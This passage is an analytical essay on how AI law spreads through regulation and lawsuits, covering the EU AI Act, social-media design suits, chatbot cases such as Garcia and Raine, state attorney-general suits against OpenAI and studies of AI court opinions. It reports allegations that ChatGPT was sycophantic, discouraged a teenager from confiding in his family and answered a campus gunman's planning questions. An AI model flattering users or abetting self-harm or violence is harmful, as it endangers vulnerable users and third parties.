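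The argument for a similar effect on AI is that training a model is expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung argued in 2022 that parts of the EU's planned AI rules would probably shape products and laws elsewhere. A developer can switch off a feature for European users, but it won't want to train a second flagship model just for them, so rules that apply at the training stage are the most likely to spread. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and its preamble says this should hold wherever the training takes place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply. South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 with special duties for "high-impact" systems, a category much like the EU's "high-risk" one.

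The evidence against it is at least as strong. Meta refused to sign the code, and it had already refused to license some of its image-reading models to users based in the EU. Bradford's theory predicts this when a company can separate its markets cheaply. Korea's fines are tiny compared with Europe's, and Japan's 2025 law has no penalties for companies. Colorado's first AI act shared the European terms "high-risk" and "deployers", but it never took effect.

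The EU has also been reconsidering its AI rules. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Earlier that year it had dropped a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Companies were slow to redesign products for rules that might change, and foreign legislators who wanted to copy the high-risk rules could not see how they worked in practice.

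## Product harm claims, from social media to chatbots

The European Commission dropped its AI liability directive, but people in the United States who believe an AI product injured them can already sue under state law on negligence and defective products. A federal statute largely protects internet companies, but lawyers found a way to use state law against social media platforms. Since 2024, some of the same lawyers have been suing chatbot developers. Few of the earlier rulings were binding on the courts that heard later cases, so the legal theory has spread mostly because these lawyers reused it.

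### Suing over the design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A website therefore usually isn't liable for a user's libellous post, although a newspaper can be liable for printing the same text as a letter. Judges have applied this protection broadly. People who sued platforms over users' threats, drug sales or abuse typically lost on a motion to dismiss, before they could see any of the company's records.

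The Ninth Circuit grants immunity only if the defendant runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore looked for claims about something the company itself had made.

Snapchat's Speed Filter let users display how fast they were moving on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car crashed after reaching 123 miles an hour. One of them had opened the filter shortly before. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that Snap, its owner, knew this. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). It reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the maker of an unsafe product, and that Snap could have made the product safer by removing the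 filter, without changing or checking anything users posted. The judges did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash.

Section 230 can bar a claim even when the plaintiff frames it as a design claim. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a man sued Grindr over the design of its dating app, which he had joined at 15 by claiming to be an adult. Four men he met through the app had raped him. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim because Grindr could have prevented those contacts only by policing its users' communications.

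The same court had allowed another kind of claim despite Section 230 in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024). A teenager had killed himself after users of an anonymous messaging app bullied him. The court rejected his family's design claims but let them sue over the company's broken promise to unmask bullies. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for its own statements, which is why the state attorneys general rely so heavily on deception claims.

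### Two judges and one set of apps

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. That year Matthew Bergman, who had spent much of his career suing asbestos companies, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center. Families and school districts later filed thousands of cases against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, who is also hearing the Eightfold case, and the California state cases went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles.

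The two judges ruled on motions to dismiss about a month apart in the autumn of 2023. Judge Kuhl held that the platforms were not products and dismissed the product liability claims, but she let the negligence claims proceed. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide whether a whole app was a product and went through its features one at a time. She allowed claims over weak age checks, poor parental controls and filters that alter a user's appearance. She held that Section 230 barred claims that the companies should have limited children's time on the apps or blocked their access late at night.

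Both sets of plaintiffs could therefore continue, though on different legal grounds, and that mattered more than the disagreement to a lawyer deciding whether to take the next case.

State attorneys general followed in October 2023, when 33 states sued Meta together in federal court and others sued in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) puts the total at 42 attorneys general. They accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children, misleading the public about the dangers and collecting data from children under 13.

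### The 2026 verdicts and the Meta settlement

The first juries reached their verdicts in March 2026, and Meta settled with most of the states five months later.

| Date | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | New Mexico against Meta, under state consumer protection law | Jury imposed $375 million in penalties |
| March 2026 | *K.G.M.*, a young woman's suit in Los Angeles | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded about $6 million |
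| May 2026 | First school district test case in federal court | Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled before trial |
| August 2026 | New Mexico against Meta, second stage | Court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people |
| August 2026 | Most other states against Meta | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion, plus more than $1 billion for Texas |

The *K.G.M.* award was small for companies of this size, but the jury had heard the design theory in full and accepted it. New Mexico could seek a penalty for each violation of its consumer protection law without proving that Meta had injured a particular child, and the two stages of its case came to $942 million.

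The states' federal case went to trial in Oakland in August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the test plaintiffs. The trial lasted less than ten days. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Fortune (2026). On August 26 Meta announced a settlement, which still needed Judge Gonzalez Rogers's approval.

Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that $12 billion of the settlement money is guaranteed. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, offer them a feed that isn't personalised, and sort its users into under-13s, teenagers and adults within a year. An independent auditor will check compliance, but its recommendations don't bind Meta and the public will probably not see its reports. JURIST reports in *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media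 use* (2026) that most teenagers would face a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram and lose access from midnight to 6 a.m.

In 2023, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the plaintiffs could not sue over measures much like these time limits. Section 230 might well have prevented a court from ordering the limits, which the states obtained by agreement.

The agreement also includes provisions that could spread its terms to other companies and states. Meta owes roughly $5 billion more, and must tighten its limits on teenagers, only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent obligations through their own settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. If a state gives a rival better terms on comparable claims, Meta gets them too, and any stricter terms Meta accepts in one state extend to every state within 30 days. Meta would save money if its competitors held out, but it also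 has a commercial reason to want them bound, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Within hours of the announcement, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to join.

The settlement has little weight as legal precedent. Meta denied the allegations and admitted nothing. A company can accept limits by contract while maintaining that no court could impose them. Haley Hinkle of the children's advocacy group Fairplay therefore went too far when she told Bansal and Hendrix that, by asking a court to approve the terms, Meta "admits what we have long known", that the law can regulate platform design. The claims of individuals and school districts also continue. As of May, the next federal school district trial was due in January 2027, according to *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech's MDL Settlement* (2026).

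Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, saw the settlement as a warning to AI developers that they would not have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy". Eight states sued OpenAI seven weeks later, though by then families had been suing chatbot companies for two years.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center, which also worked on the social media cases, represented her with the Tech Justice Law Project. These shared lawyers definitively link the social media cases to the first major chatbot case.

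The design theory served a different purpose in chatbot cases, where Section 230 is a weaker defense. On Instagram, the posts that might harm a teenager come mostly from other users, which is why the platform can invoke Section 230. A chatbot's words come from the developer's own model, so the developer will struggle to show that somebody else provided them. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss.

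Product liability claims over words face two obstacles in the United States. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products, and the First Amendment protects speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that they could not bring a product liability claim over the information in the book, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

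In a May 2025 ruling, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from the ideas its characters expressed. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count.

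In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the *Garcia* case, and no appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling that let it proceed. Other judges may follow her reasoning but are not bound by it. The main effect of *Garcia* so far has been to show lawyers that such a case can survive a motion to dismiss. Character Technologies had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025.

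### Raine v. OpenAI and proceeding no. 5431

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed suicide with it over several months. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations, and that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. They claim that the product was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn parents.

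OpenAI answered that Raine had broken its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. These defenses address causation and fault, so they would matter even if a court accepted that ChatGPT was a product.

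In November 2025 the lawyers behind *Garcia* filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California state courts, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Four of them involve suicides, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI hit with 7 new tort lawsuits* (2025). A recurring allegation is that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024 despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports a further allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release the model before Google's Gemini. Matthew Platkin, who brought that case for a private client, was New Jersey's attorney general when the state sued Meta, so government lawyers have also helped spread product harm claims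 from social media to chatbots.

California has grouped many of these cases into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law expects four suits it filed in October 2026 to join the proceeding. A coordination proceeding puts similar cases from different counties before one judge, who decides the shared legal questions and usually picks a few cases to try first. California used the same procedure for the social media cases. Judge Kuhl's view that an app is not a product does not bind the judge in the chatbot cases, but a published ruling from California's Court of Appeal would bind every trial court in the state.

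### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Whether a chatbot is a product matters because, under strict product liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. Developers argue that product liability law was made for objects, that a chatbot is a service, and that its answers are information, like the contents of the mushroom book. Families reply that OpenAI releases the same model to millions of people and chose how it behaves, what it remembers and how human it sounds.

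Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made this argument in June 2026, when he became the first to sue OpenAI on behalf of a state. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) includes strict liability claims over the design and the lack of warnings. Florida argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. It also argues that the design's dangers outweigh its benefits and that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design.

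The last point is the weakest. Florida describes the safer design as a chatbot without "the harm-causing features", and adds that OpenAI should have followed its scientists' advice and kept its safety teams. But testing and staffing are company practices, and a jury can't compare them with ChatGPT's design. Florida will need to name a feature, such as the memory that lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, and show that changing it would have prevented harm. If it can't, the state can still argue negligence, as the social media plaintiffs did before Judge Kuhl.

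Developers argue on free speech grounds that users have a right to receive the information they ask for, so a court that punishes certain answers is regulating speech by its content. xAI made a related argument against Colorado's first AI act. The families respond that they object to how the product works, not to any opinion. That distinction is easiest to maintain for age checks and parental controls and hardest for sycophancy, because a judge can't decide whether a chatbot agreed too readily without reading what it wrote.

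### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. According to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, court documents record more than 200 earlier conversations with ChatGPT, in which he asked about guns and about when and where the campus would be busiest, and received answers. Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after reading the chat logs. Unlike *Raine*, the civil suits raise the question of whether a developer owes any duty to people who never used its product.

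OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of these suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The traditional rule favors OpenAI, because people generally have no duty to stop a stranger's crime. Courts have made exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens.

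*James v. Meow Media* (2002) is a closer precedent for OpenAI. After a boy shot and killed three classmates in Kentucky, their parents sued the makers of video games and a film he had enjoyed. The Sixth Circuit held that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen his crime and that the ideas in their works were not products. A court in Florida is free to disagree. ChatGPT also received this man's questions and answered them, whereas a game maker sells everyone the same game without exchanging messages with players.

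In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because it had created the danger, and rejected its free speech defence. But the station had urged its listeners to hurry, while the Florida plaintiffs have to show that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, or at least that answering the attacker's questions made it more likely.

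How much OpenAI could have known depends on its monitoring, so the issue is difficult for a judge to resolve on a motion to dismiss. In *Raine*, the parents' evidence includes the company's own flags on their son's messages. A duty to act on such flags may tempt developers to monitor less closely, but without one a company could collect warnings and ignore them.

A widow whose husband died in a shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her lawsuit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her lawyers could cite *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its summary judgment motion, that it intended to help murderers, and OpenAI is unlikely to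 concede the same.

Causation is harder to prove for these plaintiffs than for the Raine family, because the injury came from another person's crime. Courts often find that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, unless it was the kind of risk the defendant should have guarded against. In the CoreLogic case, the Second Circuit would not hold a vendor liable for a refusal that its customer decided on, and similar reasoning would help OpenAI here. The plaintiffs' best response is that, although the gunman might have found the information elsewhere, a search engine would not have answered follow-up questions. That is plausible, but they still have to show that he would have acted differently without ChatGPT.

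### Eight complaints with identical passages

State attorneys general can avoid much of this. Under Florida's consumer protection law, the state needs to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It can then seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation without proving that the statements caused anyone's death.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe despite knowing its dangers. They also argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and human-like to keep people using it, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want product changes, penalties and damages.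 OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for different ages, including parental controls, and that states should pursue industry-wide policies.

Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight suits share counsel and contain large identical passages, so there was certainly copying among them. The announcement from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, has the same title as Nebraska's, apart from the names of the official and the state's residents.

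There is also firm evidence linking the states' claims to earlier cases. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites families' suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix note that the claims about manipulating users and collecting children's data resemble those against Meta. The connection goes beyond resemblance because five of the eight states (Arizona, Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia) had joined the 2023 federal suit against Meta, so the same offices made both sets of claims.

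The idea of suing OpenAI predates the Meta settlement. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) presents the suits as following from the settlement, but the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) is dated April 29, four months earlier. In it, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general asked for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it, for a contingent fee, a share of whatever the state recovers. The two March verdicts, five weeks before the letter, could have encouraged Iowa. The settlement probably made suing more attractive to all eight states.

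Contingent fees help explain how a legal theory can spread to so many states at once. An attorney general's office with few staff can bring a large case without paying for it up front, and the law firm it hires can reuse its research and drafting in each state. The same letter warned that claims like these "have not been litigated to judgment in any court".

The complaints differ where the states' laws do. Zweifel-Keegan uses Arizona's five counts as a guide to the complaints from states that rely only on consumer protection law. The counts cover false statements about safety, hidden design tricks that make users dependent, an inherently dangerous product, unlicensed medical and legal advice, and poorly secured tests of AI agents. Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design, as Florida had, and a claim under Arkansas's law on children's online privacy. Montana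 uses its general privacy law, which restricts features that prolong a minor's use of a service. Iowa cites harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties.

### If the state courts disagree

Counting Florida's suit, nine state courts are due to consider many of the same claims. On October 23, Texas became the tenth state to sue, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, and California followed in November with a suit calling OpenAI a public nuisance. In the Meta litigation, one federal judge handled the cases of 33 states. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the attorneys general who sued OpenAI filed separately so that local juries would hear their cases.

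OpenAI would rather be in federal court, but it lost the first dispute over this in September, when a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had stated that it was making no federal claims and was citing the federal children's privacy law only as a standard of fairness. The ruling doesn't bind judges in other states, but states that keep federal claims out of their complaints can now cite it.

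Each state's supreme court has final authority over that state's law. If the Arkansas court decides that ChatGPT is a product and the Florida court decides that it isn't, both rulings will stand. The U.S. Supreme Court could settle only the federal questions, such as whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. It would probably wait until a state's highest court had ruled, which could take years.

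Losing would hurt OpenAI more than winning would help it. A win in Idaho would not stop Kansas from pursuing its own claims, because Kansas was not a party to the case. If OpenAI lost, later courts might apply issue preclusion and hold it to the earlier jury's finding, for example that it knew a model was dangerous. However, the U.S. Supreme Court warned in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979) that issue preclusion could be unfair where earlier judgments conflict, and Florida generally requires the same parties in both cases.

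Differing orders could also vary in how widely they affect the product. OpenAI could add stronger age checks for Montana's users alone, but it is unlikely to train a separate model for them, so an order about how it trains or tests its models would in practice affect users everywhere.

Litigation over opioid painkillers is a guide to how much a single defeat would discourage the states. In November 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's public nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. Three months later the company finalised its part of a national settlement, worth up to $5 billion. It still faced thousands of claims in other states, whose courts did not have to follow the Oklahoma ruling.

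A single settlement with OpenAI is also possible, because a much larger group of states has been investigating the company. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena covered records on advertising, sycophancy and the treatment of minors, which are also the main subjects of the October suits.

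## What keeps disputes from producing precedents

If OpenAI settles the states' lawsuits, they will end without a ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Many disputes about algorithms end this way, and others never reach a judge. Two 2026 studies give some idea of how much precedent is lost. One counts federal judges' opinions about AI, and the other compares successful and unsuccessful claimants.

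### What federal judges write about

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched the US government's online archive of federal court opinions for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and kept the 727 opinions that used a search term in the first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The team worked out its categories on small batches and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest. Two people then checked 50 of the labels and found close agreement.

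| Subject of the opinion, 2006 to 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| AI used in legal proceedings | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection, including misled investors | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and equity | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

Most opinions in the largest group deal with a party that filed a document written by a chatbot, so the group provides little information about how AI affects the public. Outside that group, 22 of 342 opinions, or about 6%, are about discrimination, and *Mobley v. Workday* is one of them.

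Yu and Hutson compared these figures with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. In March 2026, 147 of its incidents, about 15%, concerned discrimination or systems that worked worse for some groups of people. Another 261 were safety failures and 84 involved disinformation, surveillance or mass influence, and neither category had a clear counterpart among the court opinions. Intellectual property produced 135 opinions, but the closest category in the database had two incidents.

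The comparison is rough because one person matched the two sets of categories and a single lawsuit can produce several opinions. The search also missed opinions that used only "algorithm" or "automated decision system", terms that probably appear more often in discrimination cases than in patent disputes. It left out state courts, where most of the suits against OpenAI are. The true gap for discrimination may therefore be smaller than the gap between 6% and 15%.

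Yu and Hutson's explanation for the gap is mostly convincing. People sue where a statute gives them a clear claim, whether or not that claim covers the worst harm. Of the 25 opinions about face recognition and similar technology, 23 raised privacy issues, and many data protection suits relied on the Illinois biometric law that lets individuals sue. Negligence law usually requires an actual injury, so a near miss produces no opinion. Yu and Hutson also blame the need to prove intentional discrimination. Constitutional claims do require that proof, but Title VII has allowed disparate impact claims since *Griggs*.

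### Claimants with evidence and claimants without

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025 and classifies them by how much the claimants could find out about the system. Claimants with full access could see the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Those with partial access could see the outputs or a pattern. For those with no access, the system stayed opaque throughout.

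Of the 120 disputes that had ended, claimants with at least some access succeeded in 101 out of 109, and those without any succeeded in 1 out of 11. Evidence played no part in that one success, in which California had locked large numbers of people out of their unemployment benefits and gave way after a public outcry.

Explanations made little difference. Four claimants received detailed reasons for a decision but could not check them, and all four lost. A borrower whose adverse action notice gives specific but wrong reasons would be in the same position.

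All six cases against online platforms failed, and Stewart attributes this to the immunity in Section 230. In one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), however, the Supreme Court relied on the limits of an anti-terrorism law rather than Section 230. Stewart also counts these claimants as having had full access to evidence, which is doubtful because judges dismissed the cases on early motions, before the companies had to hand over their records. The six cases show that a legal rule can end a lawsuit before anyone examines the algorithm, but not what happens when claimants have the evidence and face an immunity.

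Stewart did all the coding alone, though recoding 50 cases two weeks later gave the same answer on access in 47. The article describes the claimants in three losing cases as having access, but its own list of cases marks all three as having none. The coding rule is a bigger problem. Claimants who could make a specific, testable allegation counted as having partial access, and those who could only allege bias in general counted as having none. The measure of access therefore partly reflects how strong the case already was.

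Stewart admits that selection probably explains much of the result. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily in cases that look strong, and claimants who find nothing may give up. We can't tell from the figures how the 11 claimants without access would have done with it.

These figures also don't measure how many precedents there were, because many of the 101 successes involved no court decision. Stewart counted a settlement of $50,000 or more as a success, and the list also includes audits and cancelled government programmes.

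### A birth date and a secret score

Stewart uses two American cases to show the difference that evidence makes. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to HR Dive, the EEOC's complaint described an applicant whom the company rejected immediately but offered an interview about a day later, when she reapplied with a more recent date of birth and no other changes. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 people in all.

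Stewart attributes the case to patterns across many applicants, but the applicant's own experiment was simpler and probably more revealing. She changed one input, which was enough to expose the rule without the source code.

Eric Loomis could not do the same. He pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before his sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing the defendant with similar people. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores in refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

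Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not show the scores were wrong without knowing how the program weighed the facts about him. His expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether the program had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, that the judge had seen the same report as he had, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But while Loomis could confirm that police had arrested him 12 times before, he could not check whether the program gave those arrests a sensible weight.

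The justices did limit the use of COMPAS. A score may not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. Every report must also warn the judge of four things:

- The developer has kept the weighting secret.
- Nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies question whether it rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- Its accuracy needs constant monitoring as populations change.

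The Wisconsin justices therefore acknowledged most of Loomis's complaints, but left him unable to find out whether any of the problems had affected his own score. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). Such a refusal expresses no view on the merits, so the Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts.

### Settlement before judgment

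iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled in August 2023. The EEOC (2023) announced a payment of $365,000. The company also had to let the rejected applicants reapply and, if it resumed hiring, to stop asking for birth dates, according to the law firm Akin Gump. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) called it the agency's first lawsuit over AI discrimination in hiring. It ended without any major ruling on the new legal questions, as an article on JD Supra pointed out.

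The lack of a judgment in this case mattered little for the law, because rejecting people by date of birth is plainly age discrimination. A ruling would have given employers almost no guidance on software that learns its own selection criteria.

Other settlements are probably a greater loss to precedent. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found that when courts forced companies to disclose how their systems worked, clear flaws often led to settlements. If that is typical, the disputes with the best evidence are settled, and judges mostly write about algorithms that nobody has examined closely.

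### Arbitration clauses

Many contracts require the parties to take disputes to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker, instead of a court. Arbitrators usually hear cases in private, their decisions are often confidential, and later arbitrators don't have to follow them. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires American courts to enforce most of these agreements. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court held that employers may also require workers to bring their claims individually rather than as a group.

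Stewart's list includes *Rios v. Uber* and two disputes over deactivated driver accounts, one with Uber and one with Lyft. The claimants failed in all three because of arbitration clauses, so no American judge examined the software. There is more law on how an app may dismiss a driver in the Netherlands, where judges and the data regulator have dealt with Ola and Uber, than in the United States.

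An arbitration clause doesn't stop the government from suing. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let the EEOC sue on behalf of a worker who had signed one. When an agency loses interest in a type of case, as the EEOC has with disparate impact, some disputes it could have taken to court will go to arbitration instead.

### Trade secrets

Companies also resist handing over information about their systems during lawsuits. Cen and colleagues call the result a "Catch-22", in which a claimant can't show why the evidence is necessary without first seeing it.

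Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court reasoned that patents and published articles already described the method, and that studies supported it. A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021), noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies offered as proof that it worked.

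The defence in *Pickett* could also point to FST, a New York program based on the same method. A federal judge had ordered the release of its code in 2016, and an audit found that the program left out certain data in a way its documentation did not describe. Researchers later showed that this could overstate the evidence of guilt. The 2016 order helped the defence win disclosure in *Pickett*, a firmer link than most between AI cases.

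The 21 refusals are also precedents that later judges can follow, but they concern access to the code and leave open whether TrueAllele is accurate.

Cen and colleagues propose a test that avoids an all-or-nothing choice about access. A judge would first identify the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the basis of the claim. In a hiring case, this might be the chance to run applications through the software. The judge would divide that access's benefit to the claimant by its risk to the company, then do the same for the requested access. The request would pass if its ratio was at least as high, unless the company offered an equally useful alternative that it preferred.

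Suppose a judge scores the minimum access at 6 for benefit and 2 for risk, a ratio of 3. A request for the complete source code that scored 8 and 8 would fail with a ratio of 1. If the claimant instead asked to run applications and see a sample of past rejections, at 9 and 3, the request would pass with a ratio of 3. Judges have no real units for these scores, so the arithmetic would be guesswork, but the search for substitutes is the useful part. Judge Elkins's order in the UnitedHealth case similarly substituted records of use for source code.

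Stewart would let people test a system before they sue. In one example, software rejects a 58-year-old engineer who scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The proposal would give people a right to run the kind of test the iTutorGroup applicant ran, with a limit of 50 tries to stop them from gaming the system. Stewart intends it to resolve many complaints without a lawsuit, so more people might get a fair result while courts write even fewer opinions.

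### Standing and unpublished opinions

A person can sue in federal court only with standing, which requires a concrete and personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Standing is hard to establish when the injury is that an algorithm never showed the person an advertisement.

Neuhtah Opiotennione, 55, was looking for an apartment around Washington, D.C., where property managers had aimed their Facebook advertisements at people aged 50 and younger. In March 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that she had no standing to sue them, as Bloomberg Law's *Property Managers Not Liable for Age-Targeted Ads on Facebook* (2025) reports. According to the legal blog Internet Cases, she had not alleged that the managers refused her a home or shown that she would have seen the advertisements without the age limit. Facebook's algorithm also helped decide who saw the advertisements, so the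 managers benefited from a system that neither side could inspect.

Another group of house hunters had more success suing Facebook itself. Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent in New York, sat beside a white friend while both searched Facebook Marketplace with the same criteria. The friend saw more advertisements, and they were for homes in places Vargas preferred. In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that this was enough to give her standing to sue. They did not require her to identify particular advertisements, because her complaint was that Facebook had hidden them from her. The dissenting judge objected that she had not said whether her friend's results were paid advertisements, the only kind that advertisers could target.

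The majority also held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook at this stage, because the company had created the categories, sorted its users into them and given advertisers the menus for excluding people. The claims could therefore proceed. The decision might have been an important precedent for other housing cases, but the judges marked it "not for publication" and "not precedent".

Anyone can read an unpublished opinion, and lawyers may cite it, but later courts don't have to follow it. Federal appeals courts issue most of their decisions this way to save time on cases that they think add nothing to the law. The unpublished opinion in *Vargas* doesn't fit that description well, because the case split the judges and dealt with a new kind of advertising. The opinion still influenced legal advice. The law firm Pillsbury warned that it had brought "meaningful ambiguity" to the court's Section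 230 rulings.

The Fourth Circuit did publish its opinion in *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), so that ruling, which ended a claim, binds every federal trial court from Maryland to South Carolina. The ruling that kept Vargas's claim alive binds no other court. The two decisions don't directly conflict, since they involved different defendants and Vargas had a side-by-side comparison to rely on.

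### Settling to avoid a bad precedent

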